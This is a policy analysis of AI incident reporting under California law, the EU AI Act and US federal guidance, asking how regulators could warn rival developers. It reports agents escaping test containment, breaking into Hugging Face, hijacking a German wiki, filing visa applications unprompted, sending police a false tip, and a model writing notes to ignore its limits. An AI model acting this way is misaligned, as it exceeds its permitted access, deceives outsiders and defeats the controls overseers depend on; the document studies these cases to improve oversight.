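The incident is reportable in all three states because loss of control of a model caused bodily injury. The developer must report it to New York and Illinois by 4 March and to California by 16 March. If other patients are still in danger, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority in California within 24 hours.

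Cal OES then reviews the report and learns that an agent injured someone during an internal test, but the developer doesn't have to mention the contractor or the open connection. Officials can ask for more information, or send the report to the governor or a federal agency. They don't have to find out who else uses the contractor, and they aren't instructed to warn the other two developers if they do.

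In California, the report therefore stops after screening, before anyone judges whether other firms are exposed. It would probably stop at the same point in New York and Illinois, unless officials there chose to go further than California's law requires. The two rivals might see the incident counted in a total in Cal OES's report on 1 January 2028, 306 days after the developer discovered it. They would be much more likely to hear about it from the contractor, if the developer complained and the contractor then checked its other customers' tests.

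If the hospital's staff had caught the problem before it harmed the patient, the developer would probably not have had to report anything to any of the three states, even though the open connection would have been just as dangerous to the contractor's other customers.

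## Serious-incident reports at the EU AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can make every major AI developer answer the same question, which Cal OES can't do. In autumn 2026 it sent formal requests to several of them. But the EU's AI Act doesn't require the Office to share one developer's incident report, or the lesson from it, with the others.

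### Two reporting duties

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the Act, the provider of a *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk* must tell the AI Office about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", and must tell national authorities too where appropriate. Such models are broadly the most capable ones, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider is usually the developer.

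Article 73 requires providers of *high-risk AI systems*, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats this duty separately from model developers' duty to report to the AI Office. If a flaw in a general-purpose model made a hiring tool discriminate, the tool's maker might therefore report it to a national authority while the model's developer reported nothing to the AI Office.

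The two duties also have different timetables. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. A law amending the Act took effect six days before that date but didn't change it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The amendment delayed the main rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months, to December 2027, for sensitive uses such as hiring, and 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until those rules apply, Article 73 will cover few systems, if any.

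Both duties rely on the definition in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. An AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, counts as a *serious incident* if it causes one of these outcomes, even indirectly:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
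- serious harm to property or the environment

An agent that gets onto the internet from a sealed test but harms nobody therefore doesn't cause a serious incident.

The Act doesn't say how long an "undue delay" is under Article 55. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. These run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, according to the copy of the Code on an unofficial website (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

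| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

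The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. Its fields follow the Code's commitment on incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. That commitment calls for the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. It also calls for a root-cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed, and related patterns such as near misses. California requires only a short statement of what happened, so an EU report should be much more useful to an engineer at another company. Near misses still reach the Office only if they are connected to an incident serious enough to report.

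The developer doesn't have to say whether its competitors might have the same fault. But the Code does call for the developer's recommendations to the authorities, so a developer could use its report to suggest that they warn the industry.

Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. But the office that reads the report can also seek fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company therefore has some reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.

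### Does an escape from a test count?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in at Hugging Face probably fell outside the reporting rules because it happened during an internal test of an unreleased model.

But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. It was already available in Europe (European DIGITAL SME Alliance, *After an AI Broke into Hugging Face*), so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

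This seems the better reading, but it makes the duty to report depend on which models OpenAI happened to use in its test. If OpenAI had used only the unreleased model, the same break-in might not have been reportable. An exemption for testing makes sense while the test stays contained, but once a model attacks someone else's computers, the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale.

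The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test is unclear. The Code's signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", so they may have promised more than the Act requires. This matters for warnings to other developers because most of the 2026 escapes happened in tests.

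### May the Office warn other providers?

The Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78, protects trade secrets, investigations and national security. But it doesn't affect authorities' rights or obligations regarding "the dissemination of warnings", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). So it doesn't prohibit the AI Office from warning other developers.

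It doesn't give the Office a new power to warn them either, since it only preserves rights and obligations that exist elsewhere. Articles 88 to 94, which cover enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, don't require the Office to warn other providers or expressly empower it to do so. The Office could probably publish general advice, such as to check whether a test environment has an internet connection, but it would have a much weaker legal basis for circulating OpenAI's report. GovAI likewise found in September 2026 that the EU regime doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, or require independent investigation of incidents.

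Governments can share more with each other, so a report could reach many officials without reaching engineers at other developers. The Commission can exchange confidential information with national authorities, and with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality agreement. It must also consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a general-purpose model.

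Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This protects companies, but it could make patterns that take years to emerge harder to find. The reports of broken power lines at American nuclear plants looked unimportant for years, until the Byron fault showed that they mattered. The AI Office could reasonably argue that it needs old reports to monitor systemic risks, but the Act doesn't specifically let it keep them for comparison with later ones.

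A panel of independent scientists can also send the Office a *qualified alert* under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. A simple majority of the panel's members must approve the alert, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The alert must give the facts, the reasons and a contact at the provider concerned. It does not go to other providers, and the experts have signed confidentiality declarations, according to a European Commission web page. An expert who noticed the same weakness in several companies' models could therefore tell the Office, but would probably have to let the Office decide whether to warn the industry.

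### Asking every provider the same question

The AI Office's best tool for warning other providers about one company's incident is Article 91, which lets the Commission demand information from a provider. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines, but it doesn't have to say what prompted the request. The Office could therefore send the same request to every provider without naming the company that had the incident, although recipients might guess.

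This would work much like the NRC's bulletin after Byron. Each developer would have to look for the problem in order to answer, and the Office would learn how common it was.

In the earlier example of a test agent that injures a hospital patient, the developer discovers the incident on 1 March 2027. If the injury is serious, the Code requires a first report by 16 March. Suppose the Office then takes 14 days (an invented figure) to ask all providers whether their outside testers have left an internet connection open. The two rivals that use the same contractor would receive the question on 30 March, 29 days after the discovery. In California, they might see the incident counted in a yearly total 306 days after the discovery.

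The Act limits such questions. Except when it makes a request on behalf of the scientific panel, the Commission can demand only documents the Act already requires and information it needs to assess whether the provider it is asking complies with the Act. The Commission should be able to show this need easily for released models, because Article 55 also requires providers to reduce systemic risks and protect their models from cyberattacks. Providers could more easily challenge questions about tests of unreleased models, because the Act has an exemption for research and testing.

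If the answers are not good enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model and request access to its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission request changes, or restrict or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. But the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so one developer's incident report would not be enough to make a second developer fix its model. Requiring a separate evaluation will take time, but it is reasonable because rival AI models differ more than aircraft of one design do.

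A report could also reach a competitor as evidence in a case against that competitor. A company facing a possible fine normally has a right to see the evidence against it. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on access to the Commission's file and the protection of confidential information in it. If the Commission used one developer's report as evidence against another, the second might see an edited version. That would be a poor way to spread a warning, because the second developer would already be facing a possible fine.

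### What the Office did in 2026

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. On 31 July a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported their incidents to the Commission before making them public, according to the unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

If this is right, the Office had almost no time to warn Anthropic about OpenAI's incident, because OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and announced it the next day. It may have had longer to warn others after hearing from Anthropic, which found its own incidents by 24 July and published them on 30 July. Although the Office didn't yet have its enforcement powers, it could have emailed Google and Meta in those six days to suggest that they search their test records.

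The next case was less clear. In early September, researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a little-used German wiki in the spring and posted about 18,000 messages. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover of a German website* (2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had submitted an incident report and that officials were talking to the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that he would not say when the report had arrived. He said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about planned remedies.

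Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, which other journalists then took to be about the wiki, but the published accounts don't make this clear. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents targeting RubyGems, a software service, in May. The Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

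Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly. The Act's wording partly supports that reading, because nobody has shown that the agents on the wiki caused measurable harm. The AI Office may have the power to relay warnings about such events, but it will often have to learn about them from the news.

The Commission also told Euractiv that it was discussing planned changes to alignment and control techniques with OpenAI and other leading developers. It may have passed on lessons in those talks, but it hasn't said so publicly.

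On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the panel that the first formal requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

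Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin writes that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office had found insufficient.

The closest the EU has publicly come to a relay is its question about containment, which asked several developers about the kind of failure that two of them had disclosed. It was very late as a warning, because Virkkunen described the requests 80 days after OpenAI's announcement, and by then every recipient must have known about the escapes. The answers could be more valuable, because if they show that most developers share a weakness, as the replies to the Byron bulletin did, the Office could publish that finding without saying which company gave which answer, though the Act doesn't require it to.

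The Office also has few people for this work. The Next Web reported in July that the unit responsible for the new powers had 36 staff. The threshold of serious harm should at least keep the number of reports low.

### What Safety Gate does differently

The EU shares warnings about dangerous consumer products through a system called *Safety Gate*. If a national authority acts against a product that poses a serious risk, such as a toy with small parts that could choke a child, EU law requires it to enter the case in the system. The alert identifies the product, the hazard and the action taken. Authorities in other countries then look for the product in their own shops and report what they did. The Commission publishes the main details, so other toymakers can read about the hazard and check their own designs.

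Articles 79 to 82 of the AI Act copy part of this arrangement. Suppose a Dutch authority finds that an AI system breaks the rules and endangers people's health. It must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. If the problem extends beyond the Netherlands, the authority must tell the Commission and all the other member states. If the company doesn't act, the authority restricts the system and sends the others the details, including the supply chain and the nature of the risk. Unless someone objects within three months, the other countries must restrict the system as well.

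Article 73 similarly requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident involving a high-risk system, even if they have taken no action.

Under these rules, governments share information about a single product, much as they do for software flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act. The rules don't require anyone to check whether a competitor's system has the same fault, with one partial exception. The national authority must say whether the failure came from a shortcoming in a shared technical standard. If it did, and the Commission finds the restriction justified, the Commission must start the procedure for challenging the standard. That could protect every company that follows the standard, but it would probably take a long time.

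General-purpose models have no equivalent to Safety Gate. The Commission alone enforces the rules for them, so it doesn't need to alert 27 national authorities before it can act. But no event obliges it to issue an alert, and developers have no public list of the hazards found in other companies' models. The AI Office does have one advantage over Safety Gate, which is that it supervises so few companies that it could easily write to all of them.

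An alert about a model would also need different contents from one about a toy. A shop can find a dangerous toy by its name or bar code, but a developer would usually need a test to check its own model for the same problem. The Commission's template already covers the chain of events and the root cause, and the Office could turn these into such a test if the reporting developer described them in enough detail.

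## Reporting AI incidents to the US federal government

No US federal law specifically requires AI developers to report what their models do wrong. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (September 2026) reported that Congress had not settled what counts as an incident or who should investigate one. The final version of the administration's AI framework had no process for public incident reporting. Officials still began building a reporting channel in October. It covers more kinds of event than the state and EU laws do, including many near misses. But developers aren't legally required to use it, and so far the reports go only to the government.

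### Anthropic's October disclosures

In October Anthropic disclosed several things its models had done in tests without being told to. One was the episode described earlier, in which a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, and the department said its systems were never compromised, according to Hoefer.

In another case, on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page, about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote in the form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe the killer. The police department flagged the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation,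 according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, destructive submissions and the use of personal data, but did not forbid Claude to submit forms. Any developer that tests agents on live websites could easily have left the same gap in its instructions, and could check for it in an afternoon. Anthropic also found that its models had exploited flaws in outside servers and bypassed restrictions on paid data. It switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

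The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). But Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September, at least nine weeks after it was sent, and it told the police in early October, less than three weeks later. A rule requiring immediate disclosure would have shortened only the delay after detection.

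### The White House's demand

President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in early October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. After Anthropic's disclosures, the task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and act quickly to remedy any harm. Its leaders added that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

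According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. This began a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how companies should report incidents. Stan writes that this reporting should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

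In The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael threatens to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, so calling his process "voluntary" is slightly misleading. Companies may well submit more reports because of the threat, but the reports will probably be less candid.

The task force does not include CISA, the cybersecurity agency that publishes advisories about software flaws, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). CISA routinely warns companies, so its absence makes more sense if the task force's main aim is to keep the White House informed than if it is to warn other companies.

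### What counts as a control incident

CISA did help write the guidance that came out the next day, 16 October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. (The NSA is the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and also works on cybersecurity.)

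The agencies define a *control incident* as an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be explicit or implicit, and must limit the agent's task or keep the agent under human oversight. The event can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

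"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If someone hijacks an agent with a prompt injection, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. A control incident is therefore defined by its source, the agent, while an ordinary cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or its data. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

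A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The table applies both definitions to real and invented cases.

| Event | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude files visa applications on a live government site | Control incident | The agent left its practice environment without being told to |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | Unclear | Anthropic had asked for tasks on web pages and hadn't banned forms, so an implicit policy would have to cover it |
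| OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission in May 2026 | Control incident | The agents got past a control, and harm to outsiders isn't necessary |
| Staff find an open connection in a sealed test before any agent uses it | Near miss | An agent could foreseeably have used it |
| A web page's hidden instructions make an agent leak data | Not a control incident | An attacker directed the agent |

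The first four probably wouldn't have to be reported in California or the EU, because nobody suffered serious harm. The guidance could therefore bring in reports of early warning signs that those laws don't cover, including OpenAI's security alert of 27 June.

However, the agencies leave a common scale of severity to future work, and for now ask each organisation to set its own criteria and scores. One company may therefore classify an incident as "significant" while another treats the same problem as a routine bug, which would make it harder for an agency to notice that both have it.

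The agencies have also described control incidents inconsistently. An NSA press release (2026) describes them as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The guidance itself includes escapes with no outside victim, but a developer that relied on the press release might decide that these didn't count.

### What the guidance tells other developers

Several of the practices match failures from the summer of 2026:

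- limit communication between agents to intended channels (OpenAI's agents had set up their own message board)
- restrict agents to a list of approved network addresses where possible, and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway
- state the scope and limits of the task clearly in the agent's instructions
- expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently
- set up a way for outsiders to report incidents to the company

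The last of these would have helped the Philadelphia police or the owner of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. It would have helped Hugging Face less, because Hugging Face didn't know at first whose model had attacked it.

Anyone may read and share the guidance, so it already works a little like one of the NRC's information notices. But it came out 87 days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The agencies could have written all of it from public accounts, so it isn't evidence that they passed on anything from a confidential report.

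### The three reporting practices

The final stage of the guidance consists of three practices: coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly. They reach different people.

"Affected parties" most naturally means those the incident has already affected, such as the State Department or a company whose server an agent broke into. A supplier that has to repair a flaw might also count. A rival developer with the same weakness has usually not been affected yet, so this practice would help it only by chance.

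According to Hoefer, companies can use the guidance to report near misses as well as incidents to the three agencies that wrote it. All ten practices are tasks for the organisations that run the AI agents, so none commits the three agencies to check whether other developers have the same problem or to warn them about it.

A public account of an incident would reach every developer at once, but the company involved still decides when to publish it and how much to include, as Google did with its break-ins.

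The guidance could still improve the reports. Hoefer notes that it calls for companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and prepare an after-action report. California requires none of this in its short incident statement. A developer that follows the guidance will have written much of what a rival's engineers would need, and an agency would only have to remove the identifying details and send the report to other developers.

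### What is voluntary, and what the law protects

The parts of the federal system have very different legal force.

| Part | Force | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| October guidance | Voluntary | Affected parties, three agencies and the public |
| Task force's demand for immediate disclosure | Political pressure | Government |
| Michael's reporting process | Still in design; no new rule | Government |
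| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitments | Depends on the commitment |
| Cyber incident rule for critical infrastructure | Mandatory once final | CISA, which can warn others |

Any developer can follow the guidance, which does not depend on the accord. The task force's work is more closely tied to the accord. Clayton said the task force's first meeting built on the accord, and he and the national cyber director run a working group on it. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. It covers safety standards, independent audits and safeguards against AI systems hacking into other systems, according to Slashdot's *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference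 for working with AI companies over regulating them at the accord's launch.

Congress has been much firmer about cyberattacks. Under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The law also requires CISA to review reports about ongoing threats immediately for technical details that it can anonymise and send to others at risk. But the rule that puts the reporting duty into effect was still awaiting White House review in November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The duty also falls on the victim, so a hospital that an AI agent had broken into might have to report the intrusion without knowing which company's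 model was responsible.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main legal protection for companies that share information voluntarily. If a company shares "cyber threat indicators" in the approved way, nobody can sue it for sharing them, the public can't obtain them through freedom of information requests, and regulators can use them only in limited ways. The company can still be sued over the incident itself.

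An indicator is, roughly, technical information needed to recognise an attack or a security flaw. A description of a software flaw that an agent exploited would probably qualify. The false murder tip almost certainly wouldn't, because it involved no security flaw or attack on a computer. The act was written to address hacking, and it poorly fits cases where an agent simply does something it shouldn't.

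Even this protection may not last. In December, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reported that the government feared it knew too little about mounting threats, and that the problem could get worse if a key law, presumably the 2015 act, expires. Without clear protection, a company's lawyers have good reason to object to a candid report, particularly now that the Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI.

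### A one-way channel so far

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop it held on 14 May 2026, defines *information sharing* as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for collective learning and prevention. It defines *incident reporting* as a formal notice to a designated government body. By these definitions, Michael's process and the practice of notifying the government are both incident reporting. The federal system therefore only carries information from companies to the government for now, though companies are also asked to publish what they can.

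The federal government has had a plan for sharing warnings since July 2025, when the administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, power companies and other industries already have centres like this, through which members exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The proposed centre could pass one AI developer's incident report on to the others, but its stated purpose was to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. That purpose suits companies that use AI more than those that develop it, and it may not cover agents that misbehave unprompted. The developers also don't mention the centre in their accounts of how they learned about the 2026 escapes.

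NIST's report on the May workshop suggests that this work is at an early stage. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities took part, and the report covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from their unintended actions. Over 15 months after the Action Plan, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, still lists "incident information sharing" among the areas for future work. It also lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users.

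*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system in which a federal agency could respond to one developer's incident across the industry. Developers would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, and anything that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident. This definition would catch many near misses without anyone having to judge whether they were significant. Developers would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could investigate the cause and then make demands of all relevant AI providers, including those that had reported nothing. But the proposal would require a case only before public release, so it might not cover tests of unreleased models, where several of the 2026 incidents began.

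The agencies wouldn't need such a law to start warning developers. CISA and the NSA already publish security advisories, and could issue one about a common mistake in test set-ups without naming the company that made it. Who decides what to publish could be a problem, though. CAISI, NIST's AI centre, is supposed to be independent of the White House, but PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A company might hesitate to report an incident to the centre if it expected political officials to read its report.

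Companies would also have a better reason to report voluntarily if the agencies passed the lessons on to other developers. Suppose six developers each have two incidents a year (an invented number) that would interest the others. If the agencies only collect reports, each developer accepts the legal risk of making two reports and gets no warnings back. If the agencies pass the lessons on, each developer still makes two reports but receives 10 warnings. Even if only one in five of those applies to its own models, it gets two useful warnings a year.

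## Warning competitors without exposing the reporting firm

An agency that receives an AI incident report has four main reasons to keep it from the reporting company's competitors. The report may contain trade secrets, help someone sue the company, or describe something dangerous. Companies may also report less in future if the agency shares the report. These reasons justify withholding parts of a report, but rarely the whole lesson.

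### Reasons to keep a report private

It is hard for a company to explain a failure without revealing how it trains its models, builds its tests and monitors its agents. Rivals would pay for that information, which is partly why California and the EU protect trade secrets in incident reports. The company has also paid for the investigation, so sharing the results gives its competitors free research.

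But a developer can usually look for a failure without knowing how the first company's systems work. Anthropic, for example, didn't need to know which software flaw OpenAI's agents had used. A failure caused by a secret training method is harder to warn about, because the agency could describe only the behaviour and a way to test for it. Other developers could still check their models, but they wouldn't learn the cause.

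A candid report also creates legal risk. Hoefer points out that it may reveal what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 29 September 2026, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). The day before, Florida's attorney general cited a news story about the companies' undisclosed incidents when he asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI.

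A rival's engineers need to know what the AI agent did and how to look for the same behavior. They don't need most of what a plaintiff would want, such as which managers knew and when. The agency can therefore cut the most damaging parts of the report without making the warning much less useful.

A warning can also create legal risk for the companies that receive it. If a developer ignores a notice and its model later causes the same harm, the developer will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Its lawyers might therefore prefer not to get the notice, but this risk is a reason for everyone else to want it sent. The founder of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, thinks companies won't provide much better safety data until their legal and engineering departments work together more closely.

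Some findings are dangerous in themselves. If an agency describes a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons, each extra recipient could leak it before other developers have blocked it. Software companies handle this with embargoes, and the same approach should work for AI because few companies need to know. Many incident reports also contain little that would help an attacker, such as the fact that a company once left an internet connection open during a test.

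The last worry is that sharing will dry up the supply of reports. Often only the company knows about a near miss, so an agency that loses its trust may never hear about the next one. But if the agency never shares anything, competitors don't benefit from the reports anyway. Suppose it receives 100 reports a year, and sharing would reduce this to 60. If half of those 60 led to a useful notice, other developers would get 30 warnings instead of none. The agency would lose 40 reports that might have improved its own decisions, which is a real cost, but from the competitors' point of view sharing is better unless reporting stops almost completely. (These numbers are invented.)

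### Guessing the source

Removing the company's name is an obvious compromise, but it works poorly in a small industry. If five developers could have sent a report, a blind guess is right 20% of the time. Technical details make guessing easier. Suppose each detail in the notice is three times as likely to appear if developer A is the source as it would be for any other developer. After k such details, the probability that A is the source is:

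3ᵏ / (3ᵏ + n − 1)

Here n is the number of possible sources, and the formula assumes that the details are independent.

| Details in the notice | 5 possible sources | 100 possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1% |
| One | 43% | 3% |
| Two | 69% | 8% |
| Three | 87% | 21% |

The three details might be that the model was unreleased, that the company ran the test itself, and that the agents got online through a service that supplied software. These would leave little doubt about which company sent the report in an industry of five, but a lot in an industry of 100. One of the five could guess with more confidence than an outsider because it knows it didn't send the report. It would start by giving each of the other four companies a 25% probability, and the three details would raise the probability for the reporting company to 90%.

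An agency should therefore assume that competitors will work out which company sent the report. For each detail, it can ask whether the company could tolerate having its name attached, and whether the detail helps anyone find or fix the problem.

### What the notice can keep

A notice can leave out the firm's name and still describe the failure, how to look for it and how to fix it. The table shows how an agency might have edited OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident.

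| OpenAI's account | Edited notice |
|---|---|
| Agents exploited a flaw in a service from JFrog | Agents got online through a service that supplies software |
| Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed were ones no OpenAI model had solved | Begin your search with tasks that no model has solved |
| Staff saw a security alert in June and let the run continue | Stop a run if an agent gets online |
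| Names of the models, the test and the victim | Nothing |

The edited version leaves out the model's name, but a developer sometimes needs to know which model failed to judge its own risk. The agency could name the model in a second version sent to fewer people.

### Ways to release it

Security teams already have labels for this. The Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by an international association of response teams called FIRST, has five:

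- Red: only the individuals who receive the information directly
- Amber+Strict: people in the recipient's organisation who need to know
- Amber: the same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know
- Green: the recipient's wider professional community, but not the public
- Clear: anyone

An agency could send the details of an attack to one named person at each developer under Red, and publish general advice under Clear. Amber would suit the testing contractors. If an agency had sent an Amber notice to Irregular, the contractor involved in several of the 2026 escapes, Irregular could have passed it to its developer clients. But Amber doesn't let a developer pass a notice to its suppliers, so the agency would have to write to contractors directly. The labels aren't legally binding, so compliance depends on recipients wanting to keep receiving notices.

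Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have a private channel for sharing information under an industry agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is limited to risks to national security and public safety. A new jailbreak for biological weapons would easily qualify, but an agent that submits forms without permission might not.

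Delaying a notice can also protect the reporting firm, since a notice published the week after a developer suspends its tests is easy to trace to that developer. But competitors remain exposed while they wait. It would usually be better to tell them at once what to check and send the explanation later.

The agency can also ask every developer the same question, including the one that had the incident. A question such as "Can your test agents reach the internet?" contains few details, so a competitor's chance of guessing the source stays close to 25%. But a very specific question would identify the source as surely as a notice would.

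Whichever method it chooses, the agency should write the warning as a separate document from the report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argues that confusing information sharing with incident reporting can produce channels that are too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight.

### Do subpoenas make companies less candid?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating AI companies in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation became public on 30 September. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic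 executives.

If enforcement makes companies less candid, we would expect them to disclose less after learning of the probe. Until then, OpenAI had been disclosing a lot. *OpenAI flags new incidents of ‘concerning’ behavior* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company described six new cases on 16 September. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its normal limits. Other developers could look for similar instructions in their models' notes. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI promised to publish such reports regularly. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways.

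Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false murder tip in October, after the investigation was public, so the investigation didn't stop all disclosure. Walker reports that the investigation began before OpenAI's July announcement, so that announcement can't have triggered it.

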